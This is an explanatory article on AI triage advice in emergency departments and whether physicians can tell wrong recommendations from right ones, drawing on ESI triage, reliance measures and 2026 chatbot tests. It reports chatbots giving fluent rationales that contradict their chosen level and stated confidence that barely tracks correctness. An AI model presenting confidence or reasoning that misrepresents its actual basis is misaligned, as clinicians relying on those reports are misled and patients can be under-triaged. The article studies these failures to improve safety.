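# Whether physicians can knowingly accept or override AI triage advice whose errors do not show

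## Triage, AI advice and what a knowing decision requires

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments triage patients on arrival because they often lack the beds and staff to treat everyone at once, and a patient ranked too low may deteriorate in the waiting room. Some departments now use artificial intelligence (AI) software, trained on past records, to suggest an urgency level that a clinician then accepts or rejects. This arrangement relies on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes, but a wrong suggestion can look exactly like a right one, and the clinician can catch mistakes only by being able to tell the two apart at least some of the time.

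### One patient, from the door to a level

Most emergency departments in the United States sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) includes the case of a 28-year-old woman with generalised abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. The triage nurse first checks whether she needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, which would make her level 1. The nurse then checks whether she is likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, any of which would make her level 2. If neither level applies, the nurse estimates how many types of resource her care will take. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. Blood tests count as one resource, however many are run, and a scan counts as another. The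 woman is level 3.

The fourth question concerns her vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a respiratory rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider. Her heart rate is 120, her respiratory rate 22 and her blood pressure 92/50. The nurse moves her to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (one implanted outside the womb). According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, 50 to 70% of patients are placed at level 3 and wait longest, and she would have been among them had she stayed at that level.

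The nurse receives the AI's advice while doing this. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in three American departments that shows the nurse a recommended level and a short explanation within seconds. The nurse may assign that level or another. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nine Shanghai departments, where nurses likewise accept, question or override the recommendation, and physicians do not routinely take part until after triage.

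A nurse is therefore usually the first to see the advice, and the physician sees its result later, as a level already in the record. Unless the record shows where the level came from, the physician may not know whether a "3" was the nurse's judgement or the software's. The Emergency Nurses Association lets physicians with ESI training assign a level at the first encounter, but tells them not to assign a second one after a nurse has done so. A nurse may raise the level if the patient worsens in the waiting area, but it stays as it is once a physician has seen the patient. A physician who thinks the woman's level 3 is wrong therefore leaves it unchanged and goes to see her at once. This still counts as an override, meaning a clinician's decision to act on a different level from the one the AI recommended.

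Much of the evidence on AI triage is therefore about nurses. It applies only indirectly to physicians, who have different training and usually decide later, with more information.

### What makes a level wrong

Under-triage means assigning a patient a lower urgency than their condition warrants, and over-triage means assigning a higher one. Both are common without AI. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments and classed 32.2% as mistriaged, with 3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. Nurses' triage levels identified only 66% of the critically ill patients.

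Those figures depend on how Sax and colleagues defined triage errors, which they judged by what happened afterwards. They counted a level 3 patient who went on to receive a critical intervention as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two resources as over-triaged. This method is objective, but it uses information that nobody had at triage. It can also mislabel patients in severe pain, because the ESI puts them at level 2 and the method counts them as over-triaged if a single injection is all they need.

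The alternative is to ask experts. Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014), in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, compared each nurse's triage level with one that two experts agreed on in retrospect. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, point out that experts disagree with one another and may draw on information from the whole visit. They report published mistriage rates between 14.5% and 33% and no consensus on how to measure accuracy. Their solution is to have experts watch triage as it happens in seven Swiss departments, with final results due in 2029. They are also wary of written case descriptions, which give the reader preselected facts that a triage clinician would have to find. In any study of AI triage, advice is judged wrong by one of these standards, and a physician who rejects advice that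 an outcome measure later supports may still have made the better decision given what was known at the time.

### Two kinds of tool

The tool that Levin and colleagues describe (the first author works for the diagnostics company Danaher) is of the older kind, which scores structured records. It uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will need critical care or die in hospital, will need emergency surgery, or will need admission. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. The probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3 to 5. Because the recommended level is based on these risk estimates, it can be wrong if an estimate is inaccurate or the threshold is badly set.

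For the woman with abdominal pain, such a tool would receive her fast pulse and low blood pressure. The inputs that Levin and colleagues list do not include the date of her last period, although they could include a pregnancy already on her problem list.

The Shanghai tool also uses the wording of the chief complaint, but its main output is still a category, one of four levels based on the five-level ESI (Jiang and colleagues). In *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) found eight studies of hospital triage models that met their criteria. The best model scored 0.96 on a measure of how well a score separates patients who have an outcome from those who do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the studies used past records and involved nurses little, so they mainly measured the models' performance, with no clinician deciding what to do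 with the advice.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take ordinary text and answer in prose. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) retrospectively tested one that looks up triage guidelines and earlier cases before answering. Wong and Wong added the look-up step because language models are prone to hallucination, which means producing fluent statements with no basis in fact. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Workflow Efficiency via Speech Recognition and RAG* (Sun, Chu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar design for nurses in Taiwan, with speech recognition to transcribe the conversation at the desk.

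The two kinds fail differently. A structured model bases each level on a probability, which somebody can compare with what happened to the patients. A language model's answer may not include one. The difference may be hard to see on the screen, because the tool in the American departments also gives its reasons in sentences. A statistical method calculates how much each input moved the prediction, and the software puts the result into words.

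Both kinds also exist in versions for the public, such as symptom checkers and general chatbots that tell people at home whether to go to hospital. People act on that advice without a clinician reviewing it, so results from those tools provide little evidence about physicians' acceptance of AI advice.

### Accepting and rejecting

Advice is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects it. Suppose the woman belongs at level 2.

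| | Right advice (level 2) | Wrong advice (level 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Clinician accepts** | She gets prompt care | She waits with a possible haemorrhage: over-reliance |
| **Clinician rejects** | She waits although the tool was right: under-reliance | She gets prompt care because the clinician caught the error |

Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" in this sense in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Under the definition they adopt, appropriate reliance requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 used novices, so the findings may not apply to physicians.

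The table leaves out what the clinician thought beforehand. If a physician had already settled on level 3 before the tool recommended it, her agreement does not show that she relied on the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the final action *a* follows the AI's recommendation *y*ᴬᴵ when it differs from the human's, *y*ᴴ: γ = Pr(*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ).

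*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two further measures from earlier work to separate good reliance from bad. Both require the physician to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct AI advice in which she adopted the advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong AI advice in which she kept her own answer.

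An invented run of 100 patients shows why both matter. The tool is right on 90. Alone, the physician would be right on 76: 70 of those 90, and 6 of the 10 that the tool gets wrong. If she now accepts every recommendation, her total rises from 76 to 90. Her RAIR is 20 out of 20 and her RSR is 0 out of 6. Her accuracy has gone up by 14 patients and she has not told one wrong recommendation from a right one. (On a five-level scale she and the tool can also both be wrong, say at levels 4 and 3 for a patient who belongs at level 2. Neither measure counts that case.)

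To do better than blanket acceptance, she needs an error signal, which is anything available at the moment of decision that is more common when the advice is wrong than when it is right. It could be a low confidence score from the software, or a patient's grey face that does not fit a recommendation of level 4. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, and some feature appears three times as often with wrong recommendations as with right ones, seeing that feature raises the chance of error from 10% to 25%. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes leaves the chance at 10%, because it appears beside every recommendation.

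A finding that is common among wrongly triaged patients may not distinguish them from correctly triaged ones. The Emergency Nurses Association cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom staff moved up from level 3 to level 2, of whom 97.8% had a raised heart or respiratory rate. This figure alone does not establish that these readings signal a wrong level 3, because the share of correctly placed level 3 patients who had them is missing. Under the ESI, nurses are also supposed to reconsider level 3 on exactly these vital signs.

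Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it adequately. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias includes errors of commission, such as accepting an incorrect triage level of 3, and errors of omission, such as not rechecking a patient because no alert appeared. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, high workload, complex tasks and time pressure make the bias more likely. All three are common in emergency departments.

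Physicians can also accept an error without automation bias. If the woman's pulse, breathing and blood pressure had all been normal and nobody had asked about her last period, a careful physician could have read everything on the screen and still agreed with level 3. Telling physicians to be more vigilant helps with automation bias but does little when nothing on the screen points to the error.

### Consent as a model for the physician's decision

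Informed acceptance means following advice with enough understanding of its basis and likely errors, and enough freedom to refuse it, for the decision to be the clinician's own. The idea is based on informed consent, the doctrine that a patient must agree to treatment knowingly and freely. Informed consent usually requires disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and capacity. *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare* describes a patient who willingly receives the relevant information, understands it, weighs the alternatives and communicates a decision.

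The doctrine concerns patients, so it applies to physicians only by analogy. The analogy is limited because a patient decides about her own body and may refuse for any reason or none. A physician decides for someone else, owes that person a good reason, and cannot waive anything on the patient's behalf by accepting the advice. Whether patients must agree to the use of AI in their care is a separate legal question.

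*Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that some American jurisdictions require doctors to tell patients what a reasonable physician would disclose, while others require what a reasonable patient would find significant. When software gives the advice, the physician receives it, so the counterpart of the second standard is what a reasonable physician would want to know before acting on it. That would include the outcome the model predicts, the information it lacked, its error rate in similar patients, and any sign that its prediction for this patient is uncertain. For the woman with abdominal pain, a line stating that the model had no record of her last period would be more useful than a page of performance statistics. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that dense technical language does not create understanding in patients,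 and the same applies to physicians here.

**Capacity.** Physicians can make medical decisions in general, but judging a triage level requires a more specific capacity. The ESI presupposes triage experience, and a physician without training in it may not know what separates level 3 from level 2. The capacity to judge also varies over a working day. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks and when their shift is ending.

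**Voluntariness.** A physician who is formally allowed to reject the advice can still feel unable to. Respondents to the survey in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* worried that physicians would avoid disagreeing with AI and fear legal consequences if something went wrong. Among 162 nurses in the Shanghai survey, those who felt able to question or override the tool without blame had a more favourable attitude to it (standardised coefficient 0.40). Jiang and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions at a single point in time, so the result does not show that nurses who feel safe from blame reject more wrong advice.

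Understanding is the hardest element to settle, because people disagree about how much is enough. Some of the German medical students in *Clinicians' roles and necessary levels of understanding* would rely on a tool once studies showed that it made fewer mistakes, and would defend that choice even if the patient was harmed. The obstetricians and midwives in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* did not expect a foolproof tool either, but they wanted to know its limitations and to keep deciding for themselves what to believe about the patient.

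The students have a point, since blanket acceptance beat the physician's own judgement by 14 in the invented run of 100 patients. But they are defending a policy that a hospital could adopt before any patient arrives, and under that policy the physician's review of the single case adds nothing. The physician may know that the tool errs one time in ten, but to accept or override this particular level 3 knowingly, they also need some evidence about this recommendation, from either the software or the patient.

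## Why wrong triage advice can look like right advice

Triage software turns an incomplete description of a patient into a single triage level, and can lose details that would have made a physician suspicious, such as a missing measurement or a near tie between two levels. A language model may then add fluent prose and a confidence figure, which can look similar whether the level is right or wrong. Researchers documented these problems in 2026 by testing chatbots on written cases.

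### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that gives health guidance to the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began testing its triage advice two days later and published the results in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote two versions of each of 30 clinical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. They collected 960 responses by running each of these 60 cases 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care.

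The prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, a triage letter from A to D, and a confidence figure from 0 to 100%. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. Three physicians used published guidelines to set the correct answers. They accepted only one letter for the "clear" cases, which made up half of the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring letters for the rest.

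In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). All 64 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). After a reviewer for the journal questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four classic ones (stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool missed none of them.

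| Emergency | Missed, with measurements | Missed, symptoms only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four classic emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Pooling all six scenarios gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%, and a different choice of scenarios would give a different figure. (The team ran the classic emergencies on 27 January, possibly on a later build of the product.) The same reviewer also objected that the 16 variations mostly left the output unchanged, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in general. It is better read as a finding about one asthma case, plus a less consistent failure on one ketoacidosis case.

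Those failures still show how errors look. ChatGPT Health gave the asthma patient a C, the same answer it correctly gave in 123 of 160 responses to patients who belonged at that level.

### Missing information

A model that scores structured records needs a value in every field or a rule for empty ones. If nobody has recorded a patient's respiratory rate, the software might insert a typical value or treat "not measured" as its own category, and either way it still produces a triage level. Suppose the nurse had not yet counted the breathing of the 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain, and the software assumed a normal 16 breaths a minute instead of her actual 22. Her recommended level would look exactly like one calculated from complete readings. Unless the screen marked the field as empty, the physician would notice the gap only by checking the record.

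Language models can ask about missing information, but the ChatGPT Health prompt ruled this out. It required the tool to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested models without that restriction. They rewrote the 60 vignettes as messages a patient might send and let six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answer freely. By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 answers made the advice conditional on information the model lacked, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient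 could not measure them. A physician who read that answer, rather than only the letter C, would learn which fact was missing.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources before it answers. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies. The rate was 25% when the prompt described only symptoms and history, and zero when it included measurements.

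OpenEvidence also declined to assign a triage level in 65 responses. Such a refusal, which leaves the case to a human, is called deferral. All 65 refusals were for patients who could stay at home or wait for a routine appointment, so deferral gave no warning in the emergencies with missing measurements. OpenEvidence assigned a level in every emergency, including the eight responses (12.5% of 64) in which the level was too low.

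The lower miss rate does not establish that tools for physicians are safer in general. The comparison again depends on two emergency scenarios, and the two tools were tested at different times. The prompts also read like messages from patients rather than what a physician would write to OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence over-triaged 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, against 65% for ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health missed 18 of 32 emergencies with measurements and 15 of 32 without, a difference that could easily be chance. More independent tests would help, but specialised clinical assistants rarely undergo them (Vishwanath and Oermann, 2025).

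### A close call reduced to one level

Suppose the tool that Levin and colleagues describe recommends level 1 or 2 only when a patient's estimated risk passes 5%. A patient at 4.9% and another at 0.1% could then both receive level 3, even though a slightly different blood pressure might have moved the first to level 2. If the screen shows only the level, the physician has no reason to look harder at the first patient than at the second.

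A language model can also be close to choosing a different triage level. ChatGPT Health received the laboratory results for the ketoacidosis case in 16 prompts with the same medical content. It answered D eleven times and C five times. Someone who received one of the five wrong answers saw a single letter and could not have known that most versions of the question led to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran each version only once, so the split could reflect the changes in wording or random variation between answers. They did find that in borderline cases, the tool's answer shifted in 13.3% of responses when friends or family had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise.

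Asking the same question several times might expose a near tie like this one. It would help little in the asthma case, where ChatGPT Health chose the wrong letter in 28 of 32 responses. A physician who asked again would probably have received the same wrong answer and might have found the agreement reassuring.

A larger test on psychiatric cases found the same stability. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 vignettes and a similar four-level scale. When a chatbot received the same message three times, all three answers agreed in 91% of cases. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time choosing C instead of D. In the other 763 of their 786 errors, they chose a level that was too urgent.

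Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that the chatbots put the cases in a similar order of urgency but drew the lines between levels in different places, and their accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. The researchers then worked out a relabelling rule for each chatbot that in effect moved its lines, and average accuracy rose from 51% to 68% on reworded versions of the same cases. Many of the wrong answers were therefore reasonable rankings with a badly placed cut-off, and a single letter does not show how near the cut-off a patient was.

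### Whether the forced answer caused the errors

OpenAI told Pulse, a publication for British general practitioners, that it continuously updates the model and that the ChatGPT Health study did not reflect how people typically use the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested a more specific version of this objection, that part of the failure came from requiring the model to answer with a single letter.

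In their preliminary experiment, which used an asthma case of their own, the answer format made a very large difference for three of the five models. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but when they had to pick a letter, they chose emergency care (D) only 4, 6 and 0 times out of 25, respectively. The other two, both Claude models, chose emergency care every time in both formats.

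The team then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all more recent than the model behind ChatGPT Health in January. The table shows how many answers out of 12 sent the patient to the emergency department immediately. Two other language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and a cell has two numbers where their results differed.

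| Emergency case | Original prompt, one letter | Patient's wording, free text | Patient's wording, one letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Under-triage rate** | 17% | 50% | 21% |

This time free text had the highest miss rate, the reverse of the preliminary result, partly because of how answers were scored. All the free-text answers that fell short of D counted as C, including those that told the patient to be seen the same day and listed the findings that should send them to the emergency department. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers without knowing the scores rated 20 of 23 as safe.

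Fraile Navarro and colleagues blamed the format and "not model capability" for the failure in an earlier version of the paper, but have since narrowed that claim. Each format produced new answers, so they could not fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They also tested the underlying models, not ChatGPT Health itself. Their results support the weaker conclusion that the measured miss rate depends heavily on the format. The results also suggest that newer models handle the ketoacidosis case well when they must choose a letter, but that the asthma case without measurements remains a problem in every format.

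That last case may not be a true emergency. The clinician who reviewed the answers thought a level other than D was also defensible for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses.

The objection about format matters less in an emergency department than in a chat with a patient. A consumer chatbot can give a conditional plan and wait for a reply, but a department has to assign every patient a single triage level. Software built for triage will therefore usually give a single level, and the physician will see any conditions attached to it only if the designers display them.

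### When the explanation and the level disagree

The asthma vignette with measurements describes a 36-year-old who has wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast they can breathe out, is 320 litres a minute against a personal best of 520, and their blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. In one response, ChatGPT Health called the carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and chose C. In the ketoacidosis case, one response described the results as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" and also chose C, although even mild ketoacidosis needs emergency treatment. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution, says this pattern was common among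 the missed emergencies.

The wording of AI triage advice gives little indication of whether the advice is right. A junior doctor who is unsure may hesitate or ask for a second opinion, but a language model is trained to produce plausible text and can write a calm, specific paragraph supporting either the right or the wrong triage level. The prompt in the psychiatric test put the level before the reasons, so a chatbot that followed that order gave its level first and then wrote the visible rationale for it.

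Research on smaller models may help explain how a model can describe a case well but choose the wrong triage level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues summarise a study of models whose internal workings can be inspected. Internal signals associated with medical concepts were active while the model read the case, whether it had to answer in prose or with a letter. When it had to answer with a letter, those signals were inactive at the point where it chose one. The study did not include ChatGPT Health, so this is only a possible explanation for its errors.

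An expert could spot an error from some of these mismatches. A physician who reads "diabetic ketoacidosis" next to advice to see a doctor within two days should realise that one of the two is wrong. Some of the psychiatric examples are even more obvious. Two chatbots recommended immediate hospital care for a confused elderly man found wandering on a main road in freezing weather, yet gave him level C. One of them also gave level C to a person who had tried to force their way into a home with a hunting knife and said they would act when released.

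Most of the mismatches were less obvious. Weilnhammer and colleagues examined the chatbots' rationales for all 23 missed emergencies. In 20, the chatbot described serious deterioration or danger but still chose the lower triage level, often because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not currently violent. Seven of the 15 chatbots did this with a patient who had severe panic disorder, had eaten and drunk too little for five days and could not stay safe without supervision.

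Correct answers may contain the same kind of reasoning as wrong ones, which would make the two hard for a physician to tell apart. The absence of a suicide plan is a good reason to assign C to some patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues give examples only from missed emergencies, and Weilnhammer and colleagues audited only missed emergencies, so neither team reports how often a correct C comes with a similar explanation.

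How useful the mismatch is depends on that missing number. Suppose one C in ten is wrong, and every wrong C comes with an explanation that mentions a serious danger. If half of the correct Cs also come with such an explanation, seeing one raises the chance of error from 10% to only 18%. If just one correct C in 20 does, the chance rises to 69%, and the physician has a strong reason to check.

She would also need enough knowledge to recognise the mismatch, which in the ketoacidosis case is roughly the knowledge needed to triage the patient without the tool. The explanation could still draw her attention to a result she had overlooked. These tests could not show whether explanations have that effect on physicians, because no physician received a recommendation and had to accept or reject it. Physicians set the correct triage levels in the ChatGPT Health test, and 50 clinicians rated the psychiatric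 vignettes, but neither group used the AI's advice.

### Confidence as generated text

A language model writes its answer in small pieces, and at each step it calculates how likely the possible next pieces are. It writes a confidence figure in the same way when a prompt asks for one, so an answer of "80%" need not match the probabilities the model calculated when it chose the triage level. Fraile Navarro and colleagues add that the figure can change with the wording of the prompt.

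A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study asked whether the tool was less confident when it was wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that its stated confidence averaged 79.3% for correct responses and 76.1% for wrong ones. Individual figures typically varied by about eight points around those averages, so the two groups overlapped heavily. If both were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen correct response would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The tool's stated confidence is therefore a poor way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

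The small difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette, and they concluded that the figure was not informative. That comparison may be too strict for a physician, who sees different patients rather than 16 versions of one. A figure that was lower for difficult cases would help her even if it did not vary between versions of the same case. But a three-point gap is too small to notice on a screen, and with only 60 vignettes tested, it might not appear in new ones.

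About 81% of the 960 responses were correct, counting either acceptable letter as correct in the borderline cases, and the average stated confidence was about 79%. A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. A hospital that compared only the two averages might have concluded that the tool was well calibrated, although just 48% of its responses to the two original emergencies were correct.

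Other methods can produce better confidence scores, for example by using a model's internal probabilities instead of its stated confidence. The psychiatric test simply asked each chatbot to rate its confidence as low, medium, high or unknown. Of the 1,665 ratings that Weilnhammer and colleagues obtained, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A physician who double-checked every answer with a lower rating would have reviewed about 73 answers and found none of the missed emergencies.

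## What a physician can catch when the advice carries no warning

When the screen shows only a triage level, the physician has to find evidence of an error herself. That evidence has to be strong, because a tool that is wrong one time in ten gives nine right recommendations for every wrong one.

### How much a signal is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a feature points to an error. It is the share of wrong recommendations that come with the feature, divided by the share of right ones that do:

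odds of error after seeing it = odds before × Pr(feature | wrong) / Pr(feature | right)

If 10% of the advice is wrong, the odds that any one piece is wrong are 1 to 9. A feature three times as common in wrong advice as in correct advice raises those odds to 3 to 9. A feature about equally common in both, such as the "high" confidence rating in the psychiatric test, barely changes the odds, however noticeable it is.

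A display can change people's decisions without helping them spot errors. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, because participants followed more of the correct advice. But the explanations increased agreement with the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In one of the comparisons, participants overrode 40.0% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

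*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. An explanation computed from the patient's data and the recommendation adds no information to them, so it cannot change the decision of an ideal reasoner who has already taken both into account. An explanation can still remind a physician of a result she overlooked, but any new information has to come from another source.

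### What the software was never told

When the advice carries no warning, the obvious place for a physician to look for signs of an error is the patient. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) gives the example of two patients with identical chest X-rays. If a physician can correctly tell which of them has atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), she must know something that the image does not contain.

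Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for this kind of knowledge in the records of 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. For such patients, guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up nine items such as haemoglobin, blood pressure and pulse. The researchers grouped patients with the same score and tested whether the physician's decision to admit still predicted who would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or come back after being sent home. The decision was predictive at most values of the score, and also within groups that simple decision trees, using the nine items and the score, could not usefully divide further.

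So the physicians knew something the score missed, but it made little difference on average. Adding their decisions to the statistical prediction reduced its mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could be due to chance. Alur and colleagues also claim that no predictive algorithm could reproduce what the physicians contributed, but their main test covered only simple trees with a handful of inputs. A model that used the whole record might capture some of it. The physicians were also deciding about admission, when they probably knew more than anyone does at triage.

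At the desk, much of the extra information is how the patient looks. In *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality*, Iversen, Forberg and colleagues (2015) had phlebotomists (staff who take blood samples) assign a triage colour to patients at a Danish hospital after a glance and a word about the main complaint. Trained nurses triaged the same patients with the department's formal system. Across 6,383 admissions, the phlebotomists were better than the formal system at distinguishing patients who died within 30 days from those who survived, scoring 0.73 against 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The two methods agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

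That result is surprising, but death within 30 days is a poor measure of urgency. A patient with terminal cancer can look very ill and need nothing in the next hour. *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* found nearly the opposite pattern. One medical student recorded what could be seen as patients arrived, and those observations predicted who needed timely attention and who needed admission, but not who died in hospital. Being unable to walk was highly predictive, and the models also used whether the patient had brought a suitcase. Few of the patients were critically ill, because the hospital sent most critically ill patients elsewhere.

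*Modification of the Emergency Severity Index Improves Mortality Prediction in Older Patients* suggests that, for patients with vague complaints, a physician's rating of 9 or 10 for "looking ill" should count as a reason to consider level 2. This rule improved the prediction of death in the study's data but still needs a prospective test.

None of these studies involved AI advice, so they don't show how often a patient's appearance reveals that a recommendation is wrong. If the woman with abdominal pain looks grey because her blood pressure is low, and the tool already has her blood pressure, her colour may add little, and the physician could learn much more by asking when she last had a period.

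*Exploiting the Features of Clinical Judgment to Improve Assessment of Disease Severity* describes a form on which emergency physicians and nurses rated from 1 to 10 how ill a patient seemed and ticked which of 46 features had influenced them. If staff filled in a similar form before seeing the AI's triage level, the hospital could later calculate how much more often they gave high ratings to patients the AI under-triaged than to patients it triaged correctly.

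The physician can also triage the patient herself and compare answers. The hypothetical physician from the run of 100 patients would, on her own, be right on 70 of the 90 cases the tool gets right and 6 of the 10 it gets wrong. If she gives the same answer as the tool on the other four errors, she disagrees with it 26 times, and the tool is wrong in 6 of those. Disagreement raises the chance of a tool error from 10% to 23%, which is a good reason to look again. But if she followed her own answer every time they disagreed, she would be wrong in 20 of the 26 cases.

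Agreement between physician and software is harder to interpret. *The Value of Context* (2024) notes that combining human and machine judgements well depends partly on whether people understand how much information the two share. If a nurse typed a pulse of 80 instead of 120, a physician working from the record and the software scoring it may both assign level 3, so their agreement is little evidence that the level is right.

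### When overrides raise accuracy

Whether a physician's overrides help depends on how many wrong recommendations she overrides and how many right ones. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong recommendations she overrides, and *f* the share of right recommendations she overrides. Because triage has several levels, she can replace one wrong level with another, so let *r* be the chance that her override of a wrong recommendation gives the right level.

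Of the right recommendations, which make up 1 − *q* of the total, she leaves a share 1 − *f* alone. Of the wrong ones, she corrects a share *sr*. Adding the two gives

final accuracy = (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*) + *qsr*

Had she accepted everything, accuracy would have been 1 − *q*. Subtracting that leaves *qsr* − (1 − *q*)*f*, so her overrides help only if

*qsr* > (1 − *q*)*f*

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derive the same condition for decisions with two options, where overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, so *r* is 1. They state it in words that also work for triage: people must override more wrong recommendations than right ones.

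Rearranging the condition gives *sr*/*f* > (1 − *q*)/*q*. When *r* is 1, the left side is the likelihood ratio for the event "the physician overrides". The more accurate the tool, the better the physician must be at telling wrong advice from right for her overrides to help. The left side must exceed 9 if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, 19 if it is wrong 5% of the time, and 49 if it is wrong 2% of the time.

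An invented example shows how demanding this is. A tool triages 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong. Without warnings, the physician overrides 60 of the wrong recommendations and 90 of the right ones, and whenever she overrides a wrong one, she chooses the correct triage level. Now suppose the software shows a warning on 70 of the wrong recommendations and 45 of the right ones. She overrides only when she sees a warning and agrees with it, which happens for 63 wrong recommendations and 9 right ones.

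| | Accepts everything | Overrides, no warnings | Overrides only flagged cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong levels corrected | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 63 of 100 |
| Right levels spoiled | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
| **Correct in the end** | **900** | **870** | **954** |

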